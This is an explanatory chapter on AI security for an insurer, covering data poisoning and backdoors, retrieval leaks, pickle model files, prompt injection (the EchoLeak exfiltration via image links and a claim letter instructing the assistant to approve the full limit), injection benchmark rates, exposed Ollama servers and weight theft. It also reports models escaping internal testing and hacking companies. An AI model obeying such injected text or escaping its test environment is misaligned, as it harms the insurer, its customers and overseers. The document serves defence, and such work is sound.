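A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same code. The NSA advises anyone who publishes a dataset as a list of web addresses to include a hash of each item, and anyone who downloads the items to discard any whose hash doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its content, because the new content has a different hash.

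Suppose the insurer buys 50,000 past claims from a data broker and the hash matches, but one of the broker's employees secretly added 300 doctored claims a week before the broker computed the hash. The match proves that the insurer received exactly what the broker published, including the doctored claims. A digital signature would also prove who published the file, but the signer may not know about the doctored claims either.

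A hash can only show whether a file has changed since the hash was computed, so a dataset has to be checked for poisoned data first. NSA says to check the dataset as far as possible before ingesting it, and then to sign it. Text crawled from the web has no trustworthy starting point, since nobody ever approved an original version to hash.

Provenance records (where data came from), which the ETSI standard requires for public training data, cover some of what hashes miss. NSA recommends keeping them in a signed ledger that also shows later changes to the data. People can add entries to the ledger but can't alter past ones unnoticed. If the broker admits to the doctored claims in June, the insurer can look up which models were trained on them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that commenters on its draft profile wanted the origin and history of training data recorded, signed and monitored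 as strictly as code. One of NIST's proposals is a standard parts list for AI systems that would include fine-tuning datasets and the document collections used for retrieval.

Tracking provenance works badly when a reputable source contains text written by strangers. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated would appear on other people's genuine websites, so a ledger of web addresses would not reveal them. For crawled data, the NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites. That makes an attack harder, but an attacker who is already posting the same claim on 190,000 pages might well meet this requirement.

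### Filters and dilution

Filtering means searching the data for poison and removing it. NSA calls this "a best-effort endeavor" at the scale of the web and doesn't prescribe a method. Filtering is difficult because an attack can succeed with few poisoned documents. If 2,500 poisoned documents reach the filter and it catches 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

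Filters are better at finding strange text than false text. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most pages with comments, but at a similar rate whether the comments were poisoned or genuine, so they weren't detecting the poison. The researchers also had a model rewrite the documents before training, as some developers do. This removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. A forged policy wording in good English is much more like those claims than like gibberish, so the insurer's best filter is probably a person who knows the policies and approves each new document before it enters the index. This is practical because the insurer has a few thousand policy files to check rather than billions of web pages.

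When there are few poisoned examples, NSA also suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" them so that the model forgets them. This advice dates from May 2025 and fits poorly with experiments Souly and colleagues published that October, in which twenty times as much clean data made no clear difference. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken one backdoor, which gives the idea of forgetting some support. But a company shouldn't count a bigger dataset as a control against backdoors.

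Monitoring a model's accuracy over time can help detect crude sabotage, but it won't reveal a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger. NSA's rule of thumb is that a slow decline suggests data drift, meaning the world has changed since the training data was collected, while a sudden change suggests an attack.

### What a model remembers

Private data can leak through the model. Because a model is trained to predict the next token, it may memorise passages that appear many times or are unlike anything else in the training data. Memorisation means storing text more or less word for word. Extraction means recovering that text, for instance by giving the model the opening of a letter and letting it continue.

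Smith and Ingram describe two related attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set by looking for signs that the model is unusually confident about it. If the set consists of suspected frauds, confirming that a customer's record is in it is enough to damage the customer. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs the training data from the model's output. Researchers have recovered recognisable faces from a face recognition model in this way.

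One customer's letter may leave a trace in a model even if it is a tiny part of the training set. The 250-document experiment is weak evidence for this, because those documents all trained the model towards the same behaviour, while a letter may occur only once. The comparison is closer when a letter is duplicated, since one that staff have saved in forty claim folders occurs forty times. NSA recommends removing duplicates and near-duplicates because they make a model fit its training set too closely, and removing them should also reduce memorisation.

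Other controls change what the model learns. Masking replaces real names and numbers with invented ones before training. This keeps a customer's name out of the weights, but people who know her could still recognise her from other details, such as a rare job combined with an unusual injury. Differential privacy adds measured noise, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. NSA notes that it can reduce accuracy and that privacy techniques in general can require a lot of computing power.

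The insurer's simplest control is to use retrieval instead of training on claim letters wherever retrieval is sufficient. The record-keepers can delete a letter from an index or restrict who may read it, but they cannot do either once a model has memorised the letter, because all users of the model query the same weights.

### The colleague's medical file

Retrieval avoids memorisation but can still leak private information in response to a legitimate question, without any attack. For example, a claims handler working on an injury claim might ask the assistant how long people usually need off work after a slipped disc. The assistant could reply with a colleague's recovery dates and attach the occupational health report they came from.

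The report was in a personnel folder that only two people could open. To build the search index, a program had read the company's shared drives with an account that could open every folder, then cut each file into passages and copied them into a database. The file server enforced the folder's restrictions, but the program copied only the text, so the passages in the index were unrestricted. When the handler asked her question, the assistant searched the whole index and found that the report closely matched it.

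An access check at query time prevents the application from revealing documents to people who aren't permitted to read them. The indexing program stores the list of permitted readers with each passage, and the application searches only the passages that the person asking is permitted to read. The check must happen before the text reaches the model. Instructing the model to keep personnel matters confidential is a poor substitute, since models don't always follow instructions.

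Copied permissions go out of date. If the personnel department restricts a folder at 9 a.m. and the index updates at midnight, staff who lost access can still search the folder until then. Checking every passage's permissions on the file server during each search would prevent this, but it would be slow. A reasonable compromise is to search with the copied permissions, then check the few passages found against the file server's current permissions before passing them on.

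The check also reproduces any mistakes in the original permissions. If someone once saved the health report in a folder open to all staff, the handler is a permitted reader and the assistant will show it to her. That mistake may have done no harm for years because nobody knew the file was there, but the assistant can find the file for her even if she doesn't know it exists.

Answers need access restrictions too. The NSA advises classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. If the assistant summarises a customer's medical report and saves the summary in the claim file, everyone who can open the file can read the summary, including the builder quoting for the roof. The access check doesn't prevent this, because the original request was legitimate.

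The developers write the access check, but the record-keepers can act earlier by leaving the personnel folders out of the index, since a claims assistant doesn't need them. The risk belongs under data because the record-keepers can address it this way. Excluding the folders is also the cheapest of these controls.

### Prompts and logs

Many applications log each request to the model and the reply. After a year, the insurer's log is a second copy of the most sensitive parts of the claims archive. It may be less well protected than the archive, since developers use it to look for bugs and tend to think of it as technical data.

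A retention limit deletes log entries after a set time. If the limit is 30 days, a thief who breaks in gets a month of entries instead of five years' worth. The limit doesn't make a break-in less likely, and it doesn't delete copies elsewhere, such as backups, a spreadsheet that a developer exported, text that staff pasted into outside tools, or records held by a data contractor. Deletion also has to be thorough, so NSA recommends overwriting drives or using another secure erasure method before anyone reuses or discards them.

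Short log retention makes poisoning harder to investigate. A false policy wording might sit in the index for six months before an auditor wonders why storm payments have risen. The insurer then needs to know which claims the wording affected, but if it keeps logs for only 30 days, it can't use them to trace the earlier ones.

The solution is to set different retention periods for different data. The insurer can delete the text of prompts and replies after a month but keep a short record of each request for several years. The record would contain the date, the claim number, and the identifier and hash of every passage the assistant retrieved. An investigator could use it to list every claim for which the assistant retrieved the false wording. A thief who stole it would still learn which documents the assistant retrieved, but wouldn't get the letters.

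## Software: models and the applications built on them

If the insurer's assistant follows an instruction in a planted document, the weakness is in the software. The software surface consists of the model file, the model's behaviour and the application code around the model. The insurer's developers fully control the application code. They handle a model file only if they download one, and influence a rented model's behaviour mainly by choosing which model to rent and what to send it.

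### Model files that run code

The insurer rents its main language model, but suppose its developers also downloaded a small model that helps to search the policy files. The best-known model format that can run code on loading is pickle, which Python programmers use to save almost any object from a running program. Rebuilding some objects requires calling functions, so a pickle file is a list of steps, and a step can call any function that the loading program can reach. An ordinary model file calls functions that create tables of numbers, but a malicious one can call the function that runs operating-system commands. The command then runs while the file is loading, with the developer's access rights.

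Safer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers, their names and their arrangement, so the loader has nothing to execute. But many downloads also include separate program files that define the model's calculations, and a developer who lets the loader run those files takes the same risk.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists model scanning and provenance tracking among the controls for the AI supply chain. A scanner checks a model file for dangerous function calls without loading it. A scanner that relies on a list of known dangerous functions will miss any that the list omits, so it is safer to permit only the few functions that a model needs. A digital signature has the same limits for a model as for a dataset, since the publisher may be careless or malicious.

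No file format, scanner or signature reveals a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. But the insurer can remove most of the code-execution risk with little effort by accepting only safetensors files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a developer can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

### How a letter becomes a command

Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the model, such as a customer who tells a chatbot on the insurer's website to ignore its rules and reveal its instructions. Indirect prompt injection comes from someone who puts an instruction in material the model will read while working for somebody else. The roof claim is indirect because the claims handler uses the assistant and the customer only writes a letter.

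The indirect kind is usually more dangerous. A chatbot with only the customer's access rights can show her little that she couldn't already see. But the claims assistant works for the handler, so a customer who controls it gains some of the handler's access.

Suppose the customer adds a line to her letter saying that the claims department has already approved the full policy limit and that the assistant should enter this amount. When a handler opens the claim, the application sends the letter to the model along with the developers' instructions and the policy extracts. If the model follows her instruction, its reply contains a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. This call names the tool for entering proposals and gives the full policy limit as the amount. The application runs the tool with the insurer's credentials, and nothing in the call shows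 whether the amount came from the policy or from the customer.

The effect can outlast the letter. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, describes how injected text can alter an agent's reasoning, enter its memory and influence later decisions. If the assistant saves a note that this customer's claims are pre-approved, it will read the note again with her next claim, even if the new letter is harmless.

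An agent's tools can also carry instructions. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool has a plain-language description. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model reads this description as trusted context, so whoever writes it can steer the model. Developers therefore need to review a tool's description as well as its code, and to review it again after every change.

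Malicious letters are harder to filter out than malicious database queries. A database query follows a formal grammar, so a program can determine exactly where the command ends and the customer's name begins, but English has no such boundary. "Please approve my claim as soon as possible" is an instruction that belongs in a claim letter, and a filter that removed every request for approval would damage most of the insurer's post. Reddy and Gujral make the same comparison in *EchoLeak* (2025) and conclude that checks against a fixed schema cannot reliably stop prompt injection.

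Filters catch crude injection attempts. Repeating the user's request around the outside text also makes it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model to write and improve injections. But *CARI* (2026) cites tests in which defences that stopped a fixed set of attacks failed once the attackers adapted.

### EchoLeak

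EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral, the email contained only text, and Microsoft's injection filter missed its instructions because they were worded like a normal request to the human recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.

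Copilot could read any email or file that the employee could read. It could not send email, so the attack used Copilot's answer to get the data out. The hidden instructions made Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image, which the employee's software automatically tried to load. The request for the image carried the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft had safeguards against this too, but the one that removed outside links missed some links, and the list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that could pass the request on.

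Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip some links and images from incoming messages, and an option that reportedly keeps Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. They call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from a product in real use. That is slightly too strong, since the known attack was the researchers' demonstration and Microsoft found no evidence of others.

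The attack depended on Copilot following the email's instructions and on the application loading external images when it displayed answers. Blocking those images would have closed this route for the data, even if Copilot had still followed the instructions.

### Measured success rates

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Several use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. For its system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, including stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. Gray Swan and its partners had chosen attacks that worked on several models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier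 Opus 4.8. For Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, the success rate with 15 attempts was 16.5%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is about four times that of Opus 5, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI and Anthropic used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set was larger, with 1,810 attacks, and Anthropic's produced a rate of only 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

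Astra looks even better in OpenAI's internal test, where 99.79% of indirect injections failed. This figure is an average over single attempts by OpenAI's own automated attacker. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that two cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 97.13% and 95.80%. A company that chose Luna over Astra to save money would let through about twenty times as many of these attacks.

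Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their attacks. In the coding and computer-use tests, a Gray Swan tool called Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, professional testers had ten attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models could reason at length before acting. The safeguards were detectors that inspect incoming material for injections. In the browser test, the safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

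| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 7.03%; 23 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 scenarios |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 7.14%; 7 scenarios | 0.54%; 1 scenario | 0.25%; 1 scenario |
| Browser use, 129 scenarios | 31.5%; 81 scenarios | 3.70%; 11 scenarios | 0%; 0 scenarios |

The zero in the last row led to The Decoder's hopeful headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but it comes from the model and its safeguards together, and a company that rents the model for its own application may not have the same safeguards. The sample is also fairly small. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a test of 129 would still have no successful attacks about one time in twenty. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from a company that sells AI security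 services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

Resistance to injection can also get worse from one model to the next. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 until it added safeguards. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in the coding test, but without safeguards 29.7% of browser injection attempts against it succeeded. The newer Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), although it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models compared. The insurer should therefore repeat its injection tests, using its own letters and tools, whenever its supplier changes the model. Reviewing the code cannot replace these tests because, as Yang and colleagues note, weaknesses in an agent's behaviour appear only when someone interacts with the running system.

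### A thousand attempts

Suppose a model resists 99% of injection attempts and an attacker can make 1,000. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. With only 69 attempts, the chance is about 50%.

Anthropic's figures do not fit the assumption that attempts are independent. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. With 200 independent attempts per scenario, the attacker should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke 13. The gap was proportionally larger in the computer-use test, where independence predicts about nine broken scenarios out of 14 and the attacker broke one. About 7.5% of attempts at that scenario succeeded, roughly 15 in all, while none of the 2,600 attempts at the other 13 did.

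Earlier results show the same clustering. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, success would have been almost certain long before the 200th.

A score of 99% can therefore describe very different situations. Attacks might succeed 1% of the time on every type of claim, or 10% of the time on one type in ten and never on the rest. In the second case, an attacker who picks one type at random and tries 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who can find out which type is weak is almost certain to. The insurer would learn more from a list of the scenarios in which attacks succeeded than from the average.

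Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker in this respect, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The insurer would probably notice 1,000 strange letters. But an attacker can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant, practise on it and send the insurer only the letter that worked. A successful attack can also be reused on other claims until somebody discovers it.

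### What the application does with the reply

An application should trust a model's reply no more than the least trusted text that went into it, because that text can shape the reply. Many developers who distrust a customer's letter still trust the model's reply to it. EchoLeak depended on an application making this mistake by treating an image address in an answer as safe to load.

Most of the remedies are old. An application can display a reply as plain text, so that a browser doesn't run code or fetch images from it. It can pass the reply to a database through a parameterised query. Ordinary code can also check the values in the reply. If the assistant proposes £40,000 for a roof and the policy covers £15,000, the code can reject the proposal with a single comparison, whatever caused the model to make it.

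Excessive tool permissions increase the damage a failure can do. The insurer's developers might give the assistant a general tool for updating customer records because one already exists, and that tool might also be able to change bank details. A separate tool that only enters a payment proposal takes longer to write but removes that possibility. The application, not the model, should also set the claim number, so that a letter about one claim can't lead the model to alter another.

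Narrow permissions help even when nobody is attacking, because an agent can't misuse a payment tool that it doesn't have. A written policy only makes some mistakes rarer. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% when it also received a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy did not reduce data exfiltration, which occurred in 4.3% of tests without it and 4.5% with it.

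### Training the model or restricting the application

The test results above are largely due to training models to resist attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models. OpenAI then trains new models to resist its attacks while still completing the user's legitimate task. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. This defence costs the insurer almost nothing beyond the price of a better model, and it does not limit which documents the assistant can read or which tasks it can attempt.

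Its weakness is that nobody can say which attacks will still work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. That is unproven, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The alternative is to design the application so that untrusted text cannot choose actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a planning model receives only the trusted user's request. The best-known example is CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with its origin and, before each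 tool call, checks whether the rules allow data from that origin to be used that way. This control still works if a model follows an injected instruction, because it doesn't depend on recognising the injection.

The protection is only as good as the rules and the software that enforces them. Python has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing it with a simpler language designed for security. Related systems include FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, which also label data and restrict its use, and Progent, which *CARI* describes as a way for developers to program an agent's privileges over its tools.

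Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. *AutoDojo* notes that such defences need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. An assistant told to deal with whatever is in an inbox can't have one, because the emails determine what needs doing. Researchers therefore measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks, since an agent that refused every task would have a perfect security score. AgentDojo, a common benchmark, has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, workplace software and the messaging service Slack. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) explains that testers record how many tasks an agent completes with and without an attack.

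### The letter that asks for approval

If the insurer relies on the model's training alone, the model will probably ignore the line about the pre-approved claim and may even warn the handler about it. But if the wording works, the model will propose the full policy limit, and the handler's review will be the only remaining control.

In a restricted design, the developers fix the steps in advance. A model with no tools reads the letter and fills in a form with the date, the cause of damage and the amount claimed. Ordinary code looks up the policy using the customer number on file, compares the amount with the cover and enters a proposal. The form has no field for approval, so the model cannot approve the claim even if the customer's letter tells it to.

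The customer could still word her letter so that the model writes £12,000 in the amount field when the attached quote says £2,000. But she could achieve much the same by claiming £12,000 herself, and insurers already have ways to deal with inflated claims. The application can label the amount as coming from the customer and block any large proposal until the builder has confirmed the quote directly.

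The design gives less protection when the decision requires judgement. If the policy excludes gradual wear, someone has to decide whether the storm or wear brought the tiles down. A model that decides this from the letter can be manipulated into the wrong answer even if it never chooses an action. A label on its conclusion only records that the conclusion depends on untrusted text. The developers can send such claims to a handler, along with any letter that doesn't fit the form, such as one reporting that a neighbour's insurer has already paid half. The main drawback of this defence is that the insurer then automates fewer claims.

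The restricted design is the better starting point for the insurer because most claims follow a fixed procedure, and a well-trained model makes errors within that procedure rarer. A general office assistant has no fixed procedure to enforce, so its developers have to rely more on the model's resistance to attack and on strict limits on what the assistant can read and send.

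## Infrastructure: the systems that train, store and serve models

The infrastructure surface consists of the systems that train, store and serve models, and the credentials that connect them. In a company that trains its own models, this includes clusters of machines with specialised chips and storage for the weights. Restricting what a letter can make the assistant do gives no protection against an intruder who reaches the machines the assistant runs on.

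The insurer has less to look after. It runs one server for the small model that helps search the policy files, and the assistant sends requests to that server's model endpoint. A vector database stores the search index as lists of numbers that let a program find passages with similar meanings. The assistant reaches the rented model through an AI gateway, software that holds the keys for several model providers and passes an organisation's requests to them. The developers build and start multi-step AI workflows on a web page called an orchestration console.

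The insurer can separate infrastructure weaknesses from software weaknesses by asking whether the weakness would remain if it replaced the model. A different model might ignore the hidden instruction in a customer's letter, so that weakness is in the software. If the search server accepts requests from anyone on the internet, changing the model would leave it just as exposed. Flaws in application code can also remain after a model change, so the insurer can ask the same question about replacing the application. Rewriting the assistant could remove a tool that changes bank details, but the search server would still accept requests from anyone.

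A flaw in the program that loads models belongs to infrastructure, because it would remain even if the company changed all its models. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) describes one in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. An attacker sends the server a malformed model file, and the server reads past the end of the file into its own memory, which may contain sensitive information. The attack arrives in a model file, like the malicious pickles, but the platform team that installs Ollama has to update the program to fix the flaw.

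### Servers that answer anyone

By default, Ollama doesn't check who is sending a request. If the owner connects an Ollama server to the internet without adding authentication, a stranger can list, use or delete the models on it.

In *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for public AI services in April 2025 using FOFA, a search engine for machines on the internet. They found 320,102 services that ran one of 15 common frameworks, including 155,423 that ran Ollama. More than 40% of the services used plain HTTP, which sends prompts and replies unencrypted. The total is probably too high as a count of language models, because the frameworks include FastAPI and Jupyter Notebook, which programmers also use for many other purposes.

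A visible service may still require a login. When Hou and colleagues sent requests without one, Ollama servers answered more than 35% of them. Open WebUI and Gradio, which provide a web page for using a model, answered fewer than 0.1%. This gap suggests that a product's default settings matter more than how careful its users are.

Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites nearly 20,000 from the search engine Shodan and 152,137 from a 362-day study, while ThaiCERT's figure is over 300,000. The counts differ partly because a long study includes servers that were online for only some of that time. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* points out that self-hosted models lack the central monitoring and abuse prevention of a commercial service, so unauthorized use that the owner misses will probably go unnoticed.

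### What came to the honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate users, which researchers set up to see who contacts it. Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark built one that imitates Ollama's responses but has no model behind it. They ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two on cloud machines in Frankfurt and two on a university network. In each place, one copy gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums.

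The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. The study doesn't include a count of how many were attacks, because the first steps of an attack look much like a routine scan by a search engine. About 79% of the requests were only queries about what software or models the server had. A few addresses also sent a large share of the total. One sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, while a typical address sent two or three.

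Another 56,063 requests were attempts to use a model. More than half were arithmetic problems such as 7 times 8, an easy way to check that a working model is answering.

The rest of the traffic gives a better idea of what the attackers wanted:

- **Computing power.** Some tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others asked for models that Ollama passes on to a cloud service, which could leave the server's owner with the bill.
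- **Credentials.** In 55 requests, the visitor gave a file path in place of a model's name. These paths led to places where a server may keep cloud keys, login keys or passwords.
- **Models that don't refuse.** There were 501 attempts to download models that someone had altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Only 19 prompts actually asked for harmful content.
- **Money from users.** In 27 requests, the visitor tried to create a model with instructions to announce a security flaw and ask for a bitcoin donation.

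Some visitors also offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently hoping that it was an agent.

The decoys contained nothing to take over, so they could not show what an attacker does after breaking in. Four machines are also too few to estimate how often attackers try a typical server, and 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four. Still, strangers found and tried to exploit these servers even though nobody had advertised them. Requiring a password would probably have stopped nearly all the attempts. The insurer's search server should also accept connections only from the assistant, since nobody outside the company has any reason to use it.

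### Consoles that run code

The June 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues describes a scanner for AI systems but doesn't count exposed services. Its main finding about these services is that their worst weaknesses are usually simple, such as model servers without authentication, consoles that run code, and configuration files accidentally left public on a web server. These files can reveal which AI providers a company uses, along with its keys for them.

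A console that runs code can be dangerous even if its software has no bugs. Many orchestration consoles let developers add a step that runs code, for example to convert dates. If the console is open to the internet, a stranger can use the same feature to run any program on the machine, with access to whatever the machine can reach.

A company's usual vulnerability scanner may miss all this. Yang and colleagues explain that many scanners can't recognise AI products because their databases are older than the products. Version numbers also cause trouble, because a scanner normally checks whether the installed version is older than the one that fixed a flaw, and some AI projects label their releases "b7824" or "latest". A clean report on the insurer's search server could therefore mean only that the scanner failed to identify the software or its version.

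Their own scanner has 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 AI products, though that count measures how much it looks for rather than how much it finds. It separates weaknesses that are confirmed, inferred from the product's version, or suspected only because the product is present. If it can't find the version, it reports every flaw the product might have. This is reasonable for a first inventory, but the platform team will waste some time on flaws it has already fixed.

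### Keys with too many rights

Programs identify themselves to one another with service credentials, such as keys and access tokens. The assistant has a key for the gateway, the gateway has one for each model provider, and the indexing program has one for the vector database.

The most common mistake is probably giving a key more rights than it needs. Suppose a developer in a hurry gives the assistant the administrator's key to the vector database, and nobody changes it because everything works. The assistant only needs to search, but an intruder who steals this key can also add passages to the index. The intruder could then insert false policy wording without touching the shared folder that the record-keepers guard.

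Keys can be exposed outside the systems that run models. Smith and Ingram describe mistakes in the automated build system of TensorFlow, a widely used library for building models. These mistakes could have let an attacker publish malicious releases and steal an access token for the project's code. Copies of keys also end up on staff laptops, where coding agents may be able to read them.

A gateway makes keys easier to manage, because the platform team can set limits, see usage and cancel access in one place. It also gives an intruder one place to steal the keys for every provider. (Attackers can get at the keys by tampering with the gateway software before a customer installs it, as they did with LiteLLM, but that is a vendor risk.)

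Each application should have its own key, with an expiry date and only the rights the application needs. Separate keys also make it easier to respond to a theft. If five applications share a key, cancelling it stops all five, so staff may hesitate to cancel it when they only suspect a theft.

### Shared machines and separate networks

Cloud providers often run several customers' programs on the same hardware. Software normally keeps these programs apart, but the hardware can leak information. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secrets from indirect signs, such as how another program uses the chip's memory. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which researchers extracted models this way from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. In another experiment, attackers with physical access to a machine recovered an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between the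 GPU and the rest of the computer.

The main defence in hardware is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data in protected memory that even the machine's operator can't read. It is still incomplete for AI. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor as well as the AI chip. Commercial products also generally don't claim to withstand physical attacks.

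These attacks matter most to companies whose models are worth an elaborate theft. A thief who wants the insurer's claim letters has easier options. Separation is more likely to fail because a query omits a customer label. If a software company keeps ten customers' documents in one vector database and labels each passage by customer, a query without the label searches all ten customers' documents. Giving each customer a separate database with its own key costs more, but then a forgotten label can't expose another customer's documents.

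Separation also needs checking after it is set up. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. In September, Anthropic attributed its own cases to a misconfigured network that let models under test reach real outside systems.

### Theft of weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission or supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief would not have to spend. Many safeguards are part of the weights, so the thief could also remove them and pass on a version without them. Developers usually have several copies to protect, because they save the weights at intervals during training and then publish the finished model to a separate store.

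In 2024 the US research institute RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises them by the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
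| 4 | The most capable state-level institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The same institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND's levels are voluntary, and AI companies have adopted them unevenly. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises measures based on RAND's report, but only once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. The framework received no credit for measurable security thresholds in that evaluation. Anthropic set its own ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop theft by non-state attackers.

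Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps ASL-3 in force, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now thinks some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy names RAND's level 4 in its industry-wide recommendations. A company that moves to level 4 alone may well fall behind its rivals, as Anthropic argues, but if every company waits for the others, none will reach that level.

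*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic's own August risk report treats its safeguards as not covering either sophisticated insiders or state attackers with previously unknown exploits. RAND's assessment and Anthropic's report therefore differ little on whether Anthropic could stop a determined state.

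The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, since copying a file leaves the original in place and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it.

Governments have mostly offered warnings and advice. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers a September warning from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA about distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. A company can lose much of a model's value this way even if its weights remain secure, so the model endpoint needs protection as well as the storage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun to recruit from US intelligence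 agencies. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should "be required to do a lot more".

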